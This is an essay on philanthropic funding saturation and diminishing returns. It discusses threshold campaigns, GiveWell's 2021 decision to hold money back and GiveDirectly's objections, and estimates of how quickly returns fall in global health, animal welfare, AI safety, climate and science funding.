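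These points matter in practice because people use neglectedness to rule causes out. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change for listing the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. That spending is a reason to think the cheapest opportunities are gone if returns fall smoothly, but it doesn't show how close a particular climate campaign is to winning.

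### Hidden zeros

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, break down the effect of a donation in another way, with each term standing for a change:

good done per dollar donated = (good done ÷ charity's activity) × (charity's activity ÷ charity's budget) × (charity's budget ÷ donation)

If any of the three terms is zero, the donation does no good, even if the charity tops an evaluator's rankings. Budolfson and Spears are particularly concerned about the last term, which is zero when other donors reduce their giving by the full amount of the gift. Good Ventures' change of approach in 2016 made this less of a worry for GiveWell's top charities.

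Large steps can instead make the middle term zero. A charity with nine-tenths of the money for a clinic can't treat any more patients until it has the rest. But a donor usually doesn't know how much more money is needed to reach the next step, so she can't be sure that her gift adds nothing.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in relation to shopping and voting. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for another 25 chickens. A customer who can't tell whether her purchase will trigger an order should therefore expect to add one chicken on average. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends this kind of reasoning. A donor can use it too, by counting her gift's effect on the chance of crossing the threshold.

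Suppose a campaign needs an unknown sum, equally likely to be anything up to $10 million, and has already spent $4 million without success. The threshold is somewhere in the remaining $6 million, so the next $1 million has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching it. If the campaign has spent $8 million without success, the chance is 1 in 2. The next gift therefore does more good in expectation when other people have already given more, which is the opposite of what one would expect from neglectedness.

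Judging a campaign one gift at a time can still be a mistake, even when the chance of success is counted. Suppose winning would save 1,200 lives, and another charity reliably saves 200 lives per million dollars. The campaign's first million has a 10% chance of winning, so it is worth 120 lives, and a donor with only $1 million should give it to the other charity. But a funder with $10 million could pay the campaign a million at a time until it won. On average this would cost $5.5 million and save 1,200 lives, compared with 1,100 if the same money went to the other charity.

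A funder who would give up after $5 million should not start, because it would spend $4 million on average and expect to save 600 lives, while the same money would save 800 at the other charity. It breaks even only if it is prepared to spend $9 million. A series of small donors could each reason correctly about their own gifts and never start a campaign that would beat the alternative if fully funded. But once others have spent $4 million without success, the next million is expected to save 200 lives, as many as at the other charity, and that number rises with each further failure.

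All this assumes that $10 million is certain to be enough. The table shows the chance that the next $1 million succeeds for donors with different starting beliefs.

| Already spent without success | Threshold equally likely anywhere up to $10 million | The same, but with a 50% chance at the start that no sum would work | Threshold between $1 million and $1 billion, each doubling equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
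| $1 million | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| $4 million | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| $8 million | 50% | 8% | 2% |

In the last column the chance keeps falling until the campaign has spent several hundred million dollars. Broi suggests that in cases like this expected returns may diminish even when the actual benefit comes all at once. So a threshold doesn't guarantee that past spending makes the next gift better. Whether it does depends on what a donor believed about the threshold before the campaign began.

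This partly helps effective altruists, because a donor can compare a campaign with bed nets without knowing the campaign's tipping point. But after a campaign has spent the same $8 million without success, reasonable-looking assumptions give chances of success from 2% to 50%. Funders argue over much smaller differences when they set their funding bars. Côté and Steuwer are right that estimates for such causes will be unreliable, though they also accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

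Some philosophers doubt that the argument works even in the original case of chickens. Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* criticises it, partly because suppliers keep buffers of stock. A customer may know enough about these buffers to be confident that she is far from a threshold, in which case her expected effect is far smaller than the average. Similarly, a donor who knows that a bill is 20 votes short can be fairly sure that her $100 won't pass it.

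Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the strongest arguments against one person acting tend to be arguments against the whole group acting too. If it would take too many people to get through the buffer, the group shouldn't try either, so the individual and the group get the same advice. This is a good answer when all the willing donors together would fall short. It doesn't settle the campaign example, where ten donors with $1 million each should back the campaign together but none should start it alone.

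Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, shows that some collective problems don't have a threshold of the right kind, and Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, also find the threshold argument inadequate. Both papers are about whether consequentialists can explain why an individual should do her part in such problems. But a donor only has to compare her chance of helping a campaign succeed with the good her money would do elsewhere.

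### The case for sticking to what works

Evaluators could accept all of this and still recommend only charities with a measured record. Côté and Steuwer take this defence seriously, and cite research suggesting that up to 75% of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. They reply that a test that can't detect a certain kind of success gives no evidence that the success is missing. If a campaign below its tipping point always scores zero, that score doesn't show that the campaign is failing. This seems right, but the 75% figure is still a good reason to start with low expectations of any untested programme, including one whose success depends on reaching a tipping point.

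A donor might also prefer a well-understood benefit to a poorly understood one. GiveWell has said that it generally prefers strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more. Côté and Steuwer think this preference is reasonable but not required, so an evaluator can't tell donors who don't share it that they are mistaken. They add that playing safe is most appealing when the safe and risky options offer the same kind of benefit. Here the safe options mostly improve health and incomes, while the risky ones may also bring freedom and justice. If effective altruists play safe every year, work on freedom and justice will always be underfunded.

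They also think that a donor worried about doing harm might prefer the campaigns. A charity that runs schools may let a government neglect its own schools, whereas a campaign against child marriage is less likely to replace anything the government was doing. But by their own account, the first families to break with a custom suffer for it, so a campaign that stalls halfway can also do harm by leaving the people it persuaded worse off.

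Côté and Steuwer conclude that it must be permissible to give either to GiveWell's charities or to groups like Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage. They don't extend this to every charity, since gifts to wealthy universities or to churches in rich communities still look like worse choices. They would favour campaigns by well-run organisations with plausible goals. Laboratory experiments suggest that publishing opinion polls and rewarding the first people to defy a custom can speed up change.

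### Which causes this affects

Côté and Steuwer exempt bed nets, and the same reasoning covers most direct aid, such as medicines and cash. They also exempt projects like water treatment plants. A half-built plant is useless, but engineers can estimate what it costs to finish. Once it is running, each extra day of operation provides about the same amount of clean water, so an evaluator only has to add the fixed cost.

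The objection is strongest for a single large change that a donor can't buy in pieces, such as ending a custom, passing a law or wiping out a disease. It is weaker when a charity takes many smaller steps. If a group asks 200 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, each company either agrees or doesn't, but the group's success rate with the first 100 is a fair guide to the next few. Some evaluators already recommend work on larger changes. The Life You Can Save recommends global poverty charities, including Oxfam, much of whose work is advocacy. Broi notes that Animal Charity Evaluators treated legal and legislative work as a high priority.

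The size of the step relative to the donor's budget also matters. Most donors could not fund a $10 million campaign alone, but Coefficient Giving could pay for all of it and judge it as a single grant. Small donors are more likely to abandon such a campaign too early, because they see millions of dollars spent and nothing achieved. After it wins, they can make the opposite mistake and give because of its superb record, even though its law has passed and it may have no further use for their money.

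## The objection that unmet need means room for money

A campaign that has achieved its goal may have nothing left to spend money on, but poverty is far from solved. More than 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and almost any of them could make good use of a thousand dollars, so telling donors that there aren't enough good ways to spend their money can sound absurd.

### Cash could reach people at once

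This objection became a public dispute in November 2021. GiveWell thought it might raise $560 million that year, but expected to find only $400 million of opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers (8x). GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) described three possible uses for the other $160 million: giving it to GiveDirectly at 1x, lowering the bar somewhat, or keeping it for later. GiveWell planned to spend about $50 million on programmes between 5x and 8x and hold the remaining $110 million.

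GiveDirectly replied the next day in *Don't wait* (2021), which said the charity hadn't expected to get any of the money. It complained that GiveWell was struggling to place half a billion dollars when Americans alone give nearly $500 billion a year to charity. It claimed that a basic income at the poverty line for all 700 million people living below it would cost less than that. This is about right, since at $1.90 a day, the poverty line GiveWell cited at the time, the income would cost about $485 billion a year, and less in practice because prices are lower in poor countries.

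Getting $1,000 to a household takes about $1,200 by the costs GiveWell later used, so the $110 million could have reached around 90,000 households, or some 400,000 people. GiveDirectly could also have used far more. Happier Lives Institute (2024) quotes GiveDirectly's claim that it could deliver over $5 billion a year. Figures in GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) imply that about 18.6 million households live in extreme poverty in the five African countries where the charity's main programme works, and that the charity has reached at most about 2% of them. One transfer to each would cost roughly $22 billion.

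GiveDirectly also worried about the effect on other donors. In *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*, Beasley (2021) reported that GiveDirectly's managing director, Joe Huston, thought GiveWell had a special responsibility because so many people rely on its advice. If GiveWell announces that it can't find good enough uses for money, they may conclude that money can't do much good. GiveDirectly's *Giving directly still means giving well* later added that recommendations built around the sum GiveWell expects to direct are little help to someone like MacKenzie Scott, who gave away $4 billion in nine months. This is fair, because a donor with ten times GiveWell's budget would need a lower bar.

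GiveWell still recommended donating to its own fund, though, and planned to hold back only money from Open Philanthropy. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of nonprofit accounting, defended the decision, telling Beasley he had seen too many organisations commit a windfall immediately and regret it.

### Waiting for something five times better

GiveWell answered that a dollar spent at 5x in a year or two does as much good as five dollars given in cash today. By that reckoning, the $110 million it held would do as much good as $550 million in cash transfers. GiveWell added that even if opportunities got 10% worse every year, a 5x opportunity would take over 15 years to decline to 1x.

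The arithmetic is correct:

5 × 0.9^15 ≈ 1.03

The value falls below 1x after about 15.3 years. GiveWell also thought 10% was much too pessimistic. It counted a gain in income as worth 4% less for each year of delay, and malaria had been declining by about 4 percentage points a year, which makes preventing it less valuable. Unspent money can also earn a return, which the calculation ignored. The decline in malaria has since stalled. Reid (2026) notes in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, a Coefficient Giving announcement, that the disease killed more people in 2024 than in 2015. Malaria nets are therefore at least as badly needed now as they were then.

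The 1x was the weak part of the calculation. GiveWell's model included no benefit to recipients' neighbours. Since 2018, GiveDirectly had been asking GiveWell to engage fully with a study in Kenya, which found that each dollar GiveDirectly gave out added $2.50 to spending or income in the surrounding area. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) explains the later increase to 3–4x. Benefits to neighbours raised the estimate to about 1.8–2x, and the rest of the increase came mainly from fewer child deaths, recipients who were poorer than GiveWell had assumed, and gains that lasted longer.

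The table shows how long GiveWell could have held money for a 5x opportunity and still done better than by giving it out as cash at the start.

| Value of cash today | Opportunities get 10% worse a year | Opportunities get 4% worse a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 15 years | 39 years |
| 3x | 5 years | 13 years |
| 4x | 2 years | 5 years |

GiveWell expected to start spending the held money in 2023. On its revised figures, waiting would still have been at least as good as giving cash, but the margin would have been much smaller than the 15-year figure suggests. If GiveWell took the Kenyan study at face value, cash would score about 4–6x, and giving it immediately might have matched the 5x programmes. GiveWell discounts the study because its estimates are imprecise and four other studies of GiveDirectly's programme found no benefit to neighbours or slight harm. GiveWell also hadn't worked out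 whether health programmes benefit neighbours in ways it doesn't count. If they do, that would favour waiting.

When the alternative beats cash by less, it also matters more that better opportunities really do appear. GiveDirectly doubted that they would, since GiveWell had taken 14 years to find five programmes, run by eight charities, that it thought worth funding. Suppose GiveWell searches for two years and gives the money out as cash if it finds nothing, and that any use of the money does 10% less good for each year of delay. With cash at 1x, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of finding something at 5x is above 6%. With cash at 3x, the chance has to be above 35%, and at 4x it has to be above 94%. GiveWell had taken a bigger gamble than it realised, though it did find many more opportunities the following year.

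The strength of Huston's worry about other donors also depends on the value assigned to cash. With cash at 1x, holding the money did as much good as an extra $440 million in cash transfers. To cancel that gain, the announcement would have had to discourage more giving than was expected that year from all GiveWell's donors except Open Philanthropy. With cash at 3–4x, losing about $30–70 million of gifts as good as cash would have cancelled the gain. GiveDirectly gave no estimate of how much giving the announcement might discourage.

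The calculation also treats help in 2023 as a replacement for help in 2021, although the later help may go to different people. A family that goes hungry in 2021 gains nothing when another family gets a bednet in 2023. Someone who cares only about the total good done can accept this, but even they should give more weight to speed if need in 2021 is unusually great. GiveDirectly pointed out that the pandemic had just pushed 150 million people into extreme poverty.

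### If saving lives is so cheap

GiveDirectly thinks GiveWell underestimates the room for money. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, who used to work at GiveWell, argues almost the opposite in *A drowning child is hard to find*, saying that there can't be much room at the prices charities advertise.

About 10 million people a year die from infectious diseases, malnutrition, and conditions linked to pregnancy and birth. If $5,000 could prevent each death, preventing them all would cost $50 billion a year, roughly the size of the Gates Foundation's endowment in 2017. Preventing the roughly 620,000 deaths a year from malaria alone would cost $3.1 billion. So either the $5,000 figure is wrong, or returns fall steeply long before spending reaches $50 billion, or large funders could close the gap for a while and have chosen not to. Hoffman thinks small donors shouldn't try to fill the gap in any of these cases.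 Hoffman thinks large funders should instead pay to eliminate malaria deaths in one country for a year and see whether deaths fall, which should be easy to see if the $5,000 figure is right.

Alexander Gordon-Brown objected that the argument compares an annual cost with a foundation's total wealth. Over a decade the cost would be $500 billion, and the Gates Foundation was giving a few billion a year. Other readers pointed out that diseases come back when the money stops. Bednets wear out after a few years, and people with HIV need drugs every year. Hoffman replied that wide enough net coverage should reduce infections for longer, and that a partial rebound isn't a return to the old level.

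Jeff Kaufman made a point closer to GiveDirectly's. Giving $1,000 to each of the world's poorest billion people would cost $1 trillion, so there would still be plenty of ways to help even if all the cheap ways to save lives ran out. In February 2026, Myron Hedderson suggested that donors might fund all the opportunities to save a life for $5,000, then those at $6,000, then $7,000. Governments in rich countries will spend millions to save a life, so the cost of saving one in a poor country could rise a great deal and still be low by comparison.

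Hoffman and Hedderson disagree less than they seem to, since both think donors can spend only a limited amount at $5,000 per life saved. Hoffman uses "funding gap" to mean the amount donors could spend at close to that advertised price, whereas Hedderson also counts more expensive opportunities. If further opportunities cost more, the next $5,000 could save a life even though $5 billion would not save a million. A small donor only needs to know that the next $5,000 will save a life, as long as large funders really will leave that opportunity unfunded.

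GiveWell's recent growth offers a partial test. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in 2025 and estimated that the money would save 86,000 lives, at about $5,000 each. It had estimated that roughly $100 million of its 2020 grants would save over 24,000 lives, at no more than about $4,200 each. The two sets of grants aren't fully comparable, and some of the money paid for things other than saving lives. But GiveWell directed about twice as much money in 2025 as in 2020, while the estimated price per life rose by only about a fifth, before inflation. This is evidence against a very steep fall in returns at this scale. It doesn't resolve Hoffman's doubt about the price itself, because the numbers of lives saved are estimates from GiveWell's models.

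New malaria funding may provide a better test. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Reid explains that this includes $2 billion for malaria over the last two years of that period. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion a year would prevent 200,000 deaths annually, about a third of the 610,000 that malaria caused in 2024. The first part of the programme will concentrate on a smaller number of badly affected countries, where such a large effect should show up even in poor statistics. The effect may take time to appear, since the Global Fund (2026) is starting its part with $55 million. Cuts in government aid could also hide it, because the new money might stop deaths from rising without making them fall.

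Hoffman's claim that large funders could close the gap looks more plausible for malaria than for poor countries' health problems as a whole. The new malaria money is about a third of Hoffman's $3.1 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's total promised funding to GiveWell for 2027 is only about 5% of $50 billion, assuming it splits the malaria money evenly between the two years. Reid accepts that more money lowers the return on GiveWell's next grant but still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity itself could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years.

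### When a cause is full depends on what a donor values

In 2021, GiveWell listed several good reasons for some donors to give elsewhere, including wanting the money to be used quickly, wanting recipients to control how it helps them, and placing more value on improving lives relative to preventing deaths. It recommended GiveDirectly to donors who cared more about speed than about doing the most good. A shortage of programmes at 8x was no reason for these donors to hold back their donations.

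The weight a donor gives to health can change the ranking. Coefficient Giving estimates that 77% of the good done by GiveWell's grants is better health. At that share, a typical programme at 6x gets about 4.6 of its 6 points from health and 1.4 from other benefits, mostly income. Cash transfers in Rwanda score 3.3x, almost all of it from higher consumption. For a donor who values health half as much as GiveWell does, the health programme drops to 3.7x and cash to 3.2x. If she values it a third as much, the programme drops to 2.9x and cash to 3.1x, so she should fund cash transfers instead. She would then consider GiveWell's health programmes full before GiveWell's bar falls to 6x.

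GiveDirectly argued that people in poverty should have more say in such weights. GiveWell had already commissioned a survey in Ghana and Kenya, which found that communities preferred saving lives to raising incomes. *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* (Beasley, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy cited the survey as a reason for giving more weight to health. Listening to recipients can therefore lead a funder away from cash. However, GiveDirectly thought the survey far too small to settle the matter, and GiveWell sees significant limitations in such surveys.

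Disagreements about the value of animals can matter even more. Suppose an animal charity could spare five hens from a year in a cage for every dollar. At 6x, GiveWell needs about $55 to do as much good as doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year, and the same money would spare 275 hens. At 20x, GiveWell would need only $16.50, enough to spare about 80 hens. A donor who thinks that sparing 150 hens matters as much as doubling the person's consumption should fund global health while programmes at 20x need money, and switch to the animal charity by the time the best remaining programmes are at 6x. A donor who gives hens no weight should never switch. These two donors could agree on every fact about both charities and still disagree about whether global health has enough money.

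### Fairness and personal connection

Donors can also have reasons that don't depend on how much good each dollar does. GiveDirectly called it "grossly unjust" that wealthy people make nearly every decision about how to help the poor. If that is unjust, it would be unjust even if GiveWell's estimates were perfect. Cash lets recipients make more of the decisions, but children under five, who account for three-quarters of malaria deaths in Africa, wouldn't decide how their families spent it.

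Fairness might also be a reason to help people whose treatment is expensive. A woman with an obstetric fistula, a serious childbirth injury, could reasonably object to waiting until donors have paid for every cheaper malaria programme, because her turn may never come if money is always short. A donor who thinks she has a claim to some help can pay for her treatment without disputing GiveWell's figures, but must accept that the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere.

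Personal connection gives a donor a reason to care about one cause. Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice* invites people to divide a gift between a favourite charity and one that experts rate highly, and adds money to both. A donor who does this can follow advice about funding saturation with only part of the gift, but the advice can still be useful for the rest. Someone who gives to cancer research because a parent died of cancer can ask which research group is short of money, just as GiveWell once pointed admirers of the KIPP schools to the branch in Houston.

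## How fast returns fall in different causes

Donors with different values will leave a cause at different points, but they all need to know how fast its returns fall. If doubling spending on global health made the next dollar do only 5% less good, few of its donors would have a reason to leave, but many would if the next dollar did half as much good.

### One number for a whole curve

Economists often model falling returns with a constant-elasticity curve, on which

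good done by the next dollar ∝ 1 ÷ (total spending)^η

Returns fall faster when the exponent η is higher, and they don't fall at all when η is 0. Each doubling of spending adds more good than the one before if η is below 1, the same amount if η is 1 (logarithmic returns), and less if η is above 1. When η is above 1, there is also a limit to the total good that spending can do.

The two imaginary malaria charities that Berger and Favaloro described can be put on curves like this. The first $10 million for bednets achieved 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, while the figures for malaria research were 2,000x and 500x. Doubling a charity's spending multiplies the total good it does by 2^(1 − η), so

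nets: 2^(1 − η) = (1,100 + 1,000) ÷ 1,100 ≈ 1.91, which gives η ≈ 0.07

research: 2^(1 − η) = (2,000 + 500) ÷ 2,000 = 1.25, which gives η ≈ 0.68

| Type of work | η | Fall in marginal return if spending doubles | Cut in spending if the bar rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, from the illustration | 0.07 | 5% | 76% |
| GiveWell's opportunities, in the 2021 model | 0.375 | 23% | 22% |
| Malaria research, from the illustration | 0.68 | 38% | 13% |
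| Anything with logarithmic returns | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| A steeper curve | 1.5 | 65% | 6% |

Berger and Favaloro chose round numbers for nets and research to explain an idea. The figures are not measurements, so 0.07 and 0.68 are not a sound basis for deciding where to give.

The estimate of η also depends on how much funding a charity already has. If other donors had already given the research charity $10 million, the same drop from 2,000x to 500x would imply an η of about 2.5, because spending would have grown by a much smaller proportion for the same fall in returns.

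Average returns over $10 million can also hide a steep fall. The research charity's first $10 million returns 2,000x on average, but on its curve the next dollar returns only about 640x, compared with about 1,030x at the net charity. A funder with a bar of 1,000x should stop funding the research at about $5 million.

The last column shows how much more sharply a funder should cut its support for GiveWell than for research when its bar rises. When the funder has more money, it should also increase its support for GiveWell more sharply. Suppose it gives $100 million each to GiveWell and to research with logarithmic returns, and the last dollar does equal good in both. If its budget grows to $330 million, it should give GiveWell $200 million and research $130 million. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2021, when it decided that GiveWell's charities and others like them should get somewhat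 more than the 10% of its giving it had previously expected.

### Why goods should scale better than people

Before looking at any particular case, Open Philanthropy expected research and advocacy to have roughly logarithmic returns, because specialists are harder to hire than bed nets are to buy.

Berger and Oehlsen gave a second reason in 2023, when explaining why Open Philanthropy was reducing its annual support for GiveWell. GiveWell expected to raise about $421 million from other donors in 2024, which would fund many of its best opportunities anyway. Open Philanthropy's money would be added to that, where the returns curve is flatter. In farm animal welfare, other donors gave little relative to the opportunities, and some of the best would often have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

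This second reason would hold even if both causes had the same η. With logarithmic returns, adding $100 million lowers the marginal return by 19% in a cause that already has $421 million and by 83% in one that has $20 million.

The next dollar can still do more good in a cause where returns fall quickly than in one where they fall slowly. The Gates Foundation was spending well over $500 million a year on global health research in 2021, and Open Philanthropy thought it plausible, though far from obvious, that the next dollar spent there did more good than GiveWell's next dollar. Open Philanthropy had not found anything that was both clearly better than GiveWell's weakest grants and able to absorb billions of dollars a year.

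Grantmakers' estimates for single research projects are little help in judging how fast returns fall as a cause receives more funding. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives the example of a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Open Philanthropy assumed that if the drug worked, 3.3 million patients a year would take it and their risk of dying would fall from 6% to 5.4%, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. It also assumed that its grant would bring this benefit forward by one year, put the chance of success at 40%, and counted $7 million for all the remaining research and rollout. The result was about 3,000x.

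More than a year after making the grant, Open Philanthropy would have changed three of these assumptions. It would have lowered the chance of success to 30%, raised the speed-up from one year to three, and assumed patients would benefit after 18 years instead of eight, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, these changes raise the result to about 5,700x. Because revising a few assumptions can nearly double an estimate, it is very hard to tell whether the next project in the same field is 20% or 40% worse than the last.

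The estimates also don't control spending very tightly. Berger and Oehlsen reported that about three-quarters of the money Open Philanthropy expected to spend in 2024 on its own health and wellbeing programmes came from budgets already promised to programme staff, and they expected some individual grants to fall below the bar. A funder that works this way doesn't check each extra dollar against a curve of estimated returns.

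### Do returns fall faster than logarithmically?

80,000 Hours treats logarithmic returns as the most likely pattern for whole problems. Its method makes well-funded causes look better than they are if returns fall faster than that, and worse if they fall more slowly. A funder that halves its bar, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026, can spend twice as much in a cause with logarithmic returns before reaching the new bar, or more than six times as much if returns follow the 2021 curve for GiveWell.

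Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* discusses how fast returns fall because this affects how philanthropists should invest. If returns fall steeply, an investment loss reduces the good a funder can do by more than an equal gain increases it, so the funder should invest cautiously. Trammell argues that returns within one cause could fall faster or more slowly than the value of money does for a typical person, for whom economists often put η above 1.

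A reader objected that a philanthropist can always help somebody else. If the value of income is logarithmic, giving $500 to a woman who lives on $500 a year halves the value of another dollar to her. But the donor can give the next $500 to a neighbour who also lives on $500 a year, and do as much good. Returns for the whole programme fall only as the donor runs out of people who are equally poor and easy to reach. The same applies to a malaria charity that can move to another district. Michael Dickens, another participant, found this persuasive for cash transfers but wasn't sure about other causes. He guessed that returns to nets fall substantially, and asked where the figure of about 0.38 for GiveWell had come from.

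The estimate came from a curve fitted to GiveWell's projections of what it could fund, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened when spending grew. Trammell also points out that donors' fortunes tend to rise together. When stock markets do well, other funders have more to give, and poor people may have more to spend on themselves. Suppose GiveWell's donors give $100 million to a cause with logarithmic returns and everyone else gives $300 million. The marginal return falls by 20% if only GiveWell's donors double their giving, but by 50% if everyone does.

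Stock markets may have little connection from one year to the next with how much good a donation can do in a poor country, especially after a natural disaster. Poor countries' government budgets and farm output don't closely follow share prices. But a donor judging whether a cause has enough money should count everybody's money, including money that arrives at the same time as her own.

A curve fitted to one funder's spending can therefore be flatter than logarithmic even when the curve for the whole cause is steeper. For cash and commodities, the reader's argument makes a low η more likely than a high one, at least while donors reach only a small share of the people who could benefit. The argument is less helpful for research or lobbying, where the next scientist or politician may be a poor substitute for the last.

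### Global health

Global health has better figures than most causes, but they imply very different curves.

| Basis for the estimate | Implied η |
|---|---|
| The imaginary net charity | 0.07 |
| GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved in 2020 and 2025 | About 0.25 |
| The 2021 model of GiveWell's opportunities | 0.375 |
| What GiveWell thought it could add within a year by lowering its bar from 8x to 6x | About 3 |

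The second row reflects a rise of about a fifth in GiveWell's cost per life saved while its grants roughly doubled. Part of that rise came from inflation rather than falling returns. But GiveWell also hired researchers and found new kinds of programmes during those years, which would have lowered the cost if spending had stayed the same.

The exponent in the last row comes from the extra $90 million that GiveWell expected from its lower bar in 2026. It is probably so high because it covers only what GiveWell could add within months. People who disagree about how fast returns fall may be thinking of different time periods.

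Delivery costs come closest to a direct measurement of how fast returns fall. Helen Keller International's vitamin A programmes cost about $2 per child per year, according to Berger and Oehlsen, so the $67.5 million it received on GiveWell's recommendation could pay for about 34 million child-years of supplementation. The price of another capsule probably changes little over that range, but the number of deaths it prevents may change a lot, because that number depends on how many children die in the next area and how many of them lack vitamin A. Grantmakers use trials and disease statistics to estimate this number rather than observing it each time they expand a programme.

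The number of child deaths also limits how high returns can stay as spending grows. Open Philanthropy calculated in 2021 that, at GiveWell's bar, saving a child under five cost about $6,000–7,000, or $4,000–4,500 if the other benefits were counted too. About five million children under five were dying each year, so preventing all those deaths at these prices would cost $20–35 billion a year. A use for $3 billion a year that was ten times as cost-effective would have to do as much good as ending child mortality. A few much better programmes may exist, but they can't absorb many billions of dollars and stay that effective.

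Finding many more opportunities that meet the current bar for cost-effectiveness would be good news, and might raise the bar. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) imagines GiveWell finding room for $5 billion a year instead of $500 million. That would be a reason to expect more good opportunities in other causes too, so a funder shouldn't automatically fund everything GiveWell found.

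Charities' own claims of need are another kind of evidence. The Against Malaria Foundation estimates that it could use $4–5 billion over six years, or roughly $670–830 million a year. A net charity can know fairly well how many nets it could buy and deliver, but its funding estimate doesn't show whether the last $100 million would prevent as many deaths as the first.

### Farmed animals

For farmed animals, a typical calculation starts from a group's past victories. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a group it calls Feather Forward, which spent $1 million over two years persuading companies to stop using eggs from caged hens and to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. It won 13 national cage-free commitments and six on meat chickens, and contributed to two global cage-free ones. These commitments affected supply chains with about 34 million animals alive at any time. Open Philanthropy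 credited Feather Forward with helping 5.4 million animals, after sharing the credit with other groups and allowing for the work of making companies keep their promises.

That is 5.4 animals per dollar on average. The next million dollars might help fewer per dollar if the biggest retailers have already signed, or more if their competitors are now easier to persuade. The average is uncertain because most companies don't publish how many animals they use. Open Philanthropy then had to judge how many years earlier the reforms came, how much they improved each animal's life and how much a chicken can suffer. It compares the result with a separate bar for farm animal work, so nobody can convert it directly into GiveWell's multiples.

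Evaluators' estimates of funding gaps suggest that existing groups can't grow very quickly. In the discussion of Berger and Oehlsen's post, a reader listed the room for more funding that Animal Charity Evaluators had found at four recommended charities:

| Charity | Room for more funding in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The Humane League | $5.2 million |
| The Good Food Institute | $5.0 million |
| Wild Animal Initiative | $1.7 million |
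| Faunalytics | $1.3 million |

The total of $13.2 million is small compared with the $100 million a year that Open Philanthropy had just promised GiveWell. The reader saw these gaps as evidence that the cause was short of money. Another reader worried that $300 million all at once could damage a movement that depends so much on activists. Both could be right, since a movement can have good uses for another $13 million but very few for another $300 million in the same year. The figures are three years old, cover only four charities, and leave out groups that donors could start.

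Uncertainty about the slope matters less here than uncertainty about the value of a chicken's life. One of the readers combined two of Open Philanthropy's older estimates. The first was that company campaigns would do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities if a year of a chicken's life mattered as much as a year of a human's. The second, a researcher's guess, was that a chicken's year was worth between 0.00005 and 10 human years. Together, they imply that the campaigns are between half as good as GiveWell's charities and 100,000 times as good. At the low end, the campaigns should get nothing, while at the high end, with logarithmic returns, spending on them would have to grow 100,000-fold before a donor should switch to GiveWell's charities.

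### AI safety and climate change

Open Philanthropy didn't apply its common bar to AI safety, which it funded from a separate portfolio for global catastrophic risks. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the growing number of good opportunities in that portfolio was one reason global health received less than they had expected in 2023. This shows what senior grantmakers believed about the value of the next dollar, but they didn't give a multiple that a donor could compare with 8x.

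AI safety research relies on specialists, so by the rule of thumb for research, its η would be near 1, and multiplying its funding by ten would cut the marginal return by 90%. But some of the money can train new researchers, which would make returns fall more slowly over ten years than over one. There is also no strong reason to think that the rule of thumb, which is for grants to medical research and policy campaigns, is accurate for AI safety.

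For climate change, it is hard to decide which funding total to use. Another $1 million adds about 0.01% to the US government's $8 billion a year. But if a donor wants to support campaigns for one overlooked technology, and those campaigns currently receive $80 million a year, the same gift adds more than 1%. The smaller total is probably the better guide to that gift, because subsidies for solar panels don't use up the opportunities to lobby for better cement. It still doesn't show how steeply returns to lobbying fall. Similarly, when a climate charity says it could use $10 million more, it shows that it has a plan for the money, but not how much less the last million would achieve than the first.

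### What scientists do with larger grants

Researchers have studied diminishing returns more directly in science, where they can compare grants with publications and citations. Most studies suggest that output grows more slowly than funding.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the national science council funding of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with four measures of their impact over four years, including numbers of articles and citations. Researchers with more money had slightly more impact, but less per dollar. Those who also had money from the national health research council did no better than those without it.

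*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon et al., 2016) also cites an estimate that a laboratory with a 10% larger budget publishes only 7.5% more articles. On a constant-elasticity curve, this gives an η of about 0.24, so doubling the budget would cut the marginal return by about 15%. Returns fall much more slowly here than for the imaginary malaria research charity, but the estimate counts a laboratory's articles, while the charity's multiple was supposed to capture the good that research does for people.

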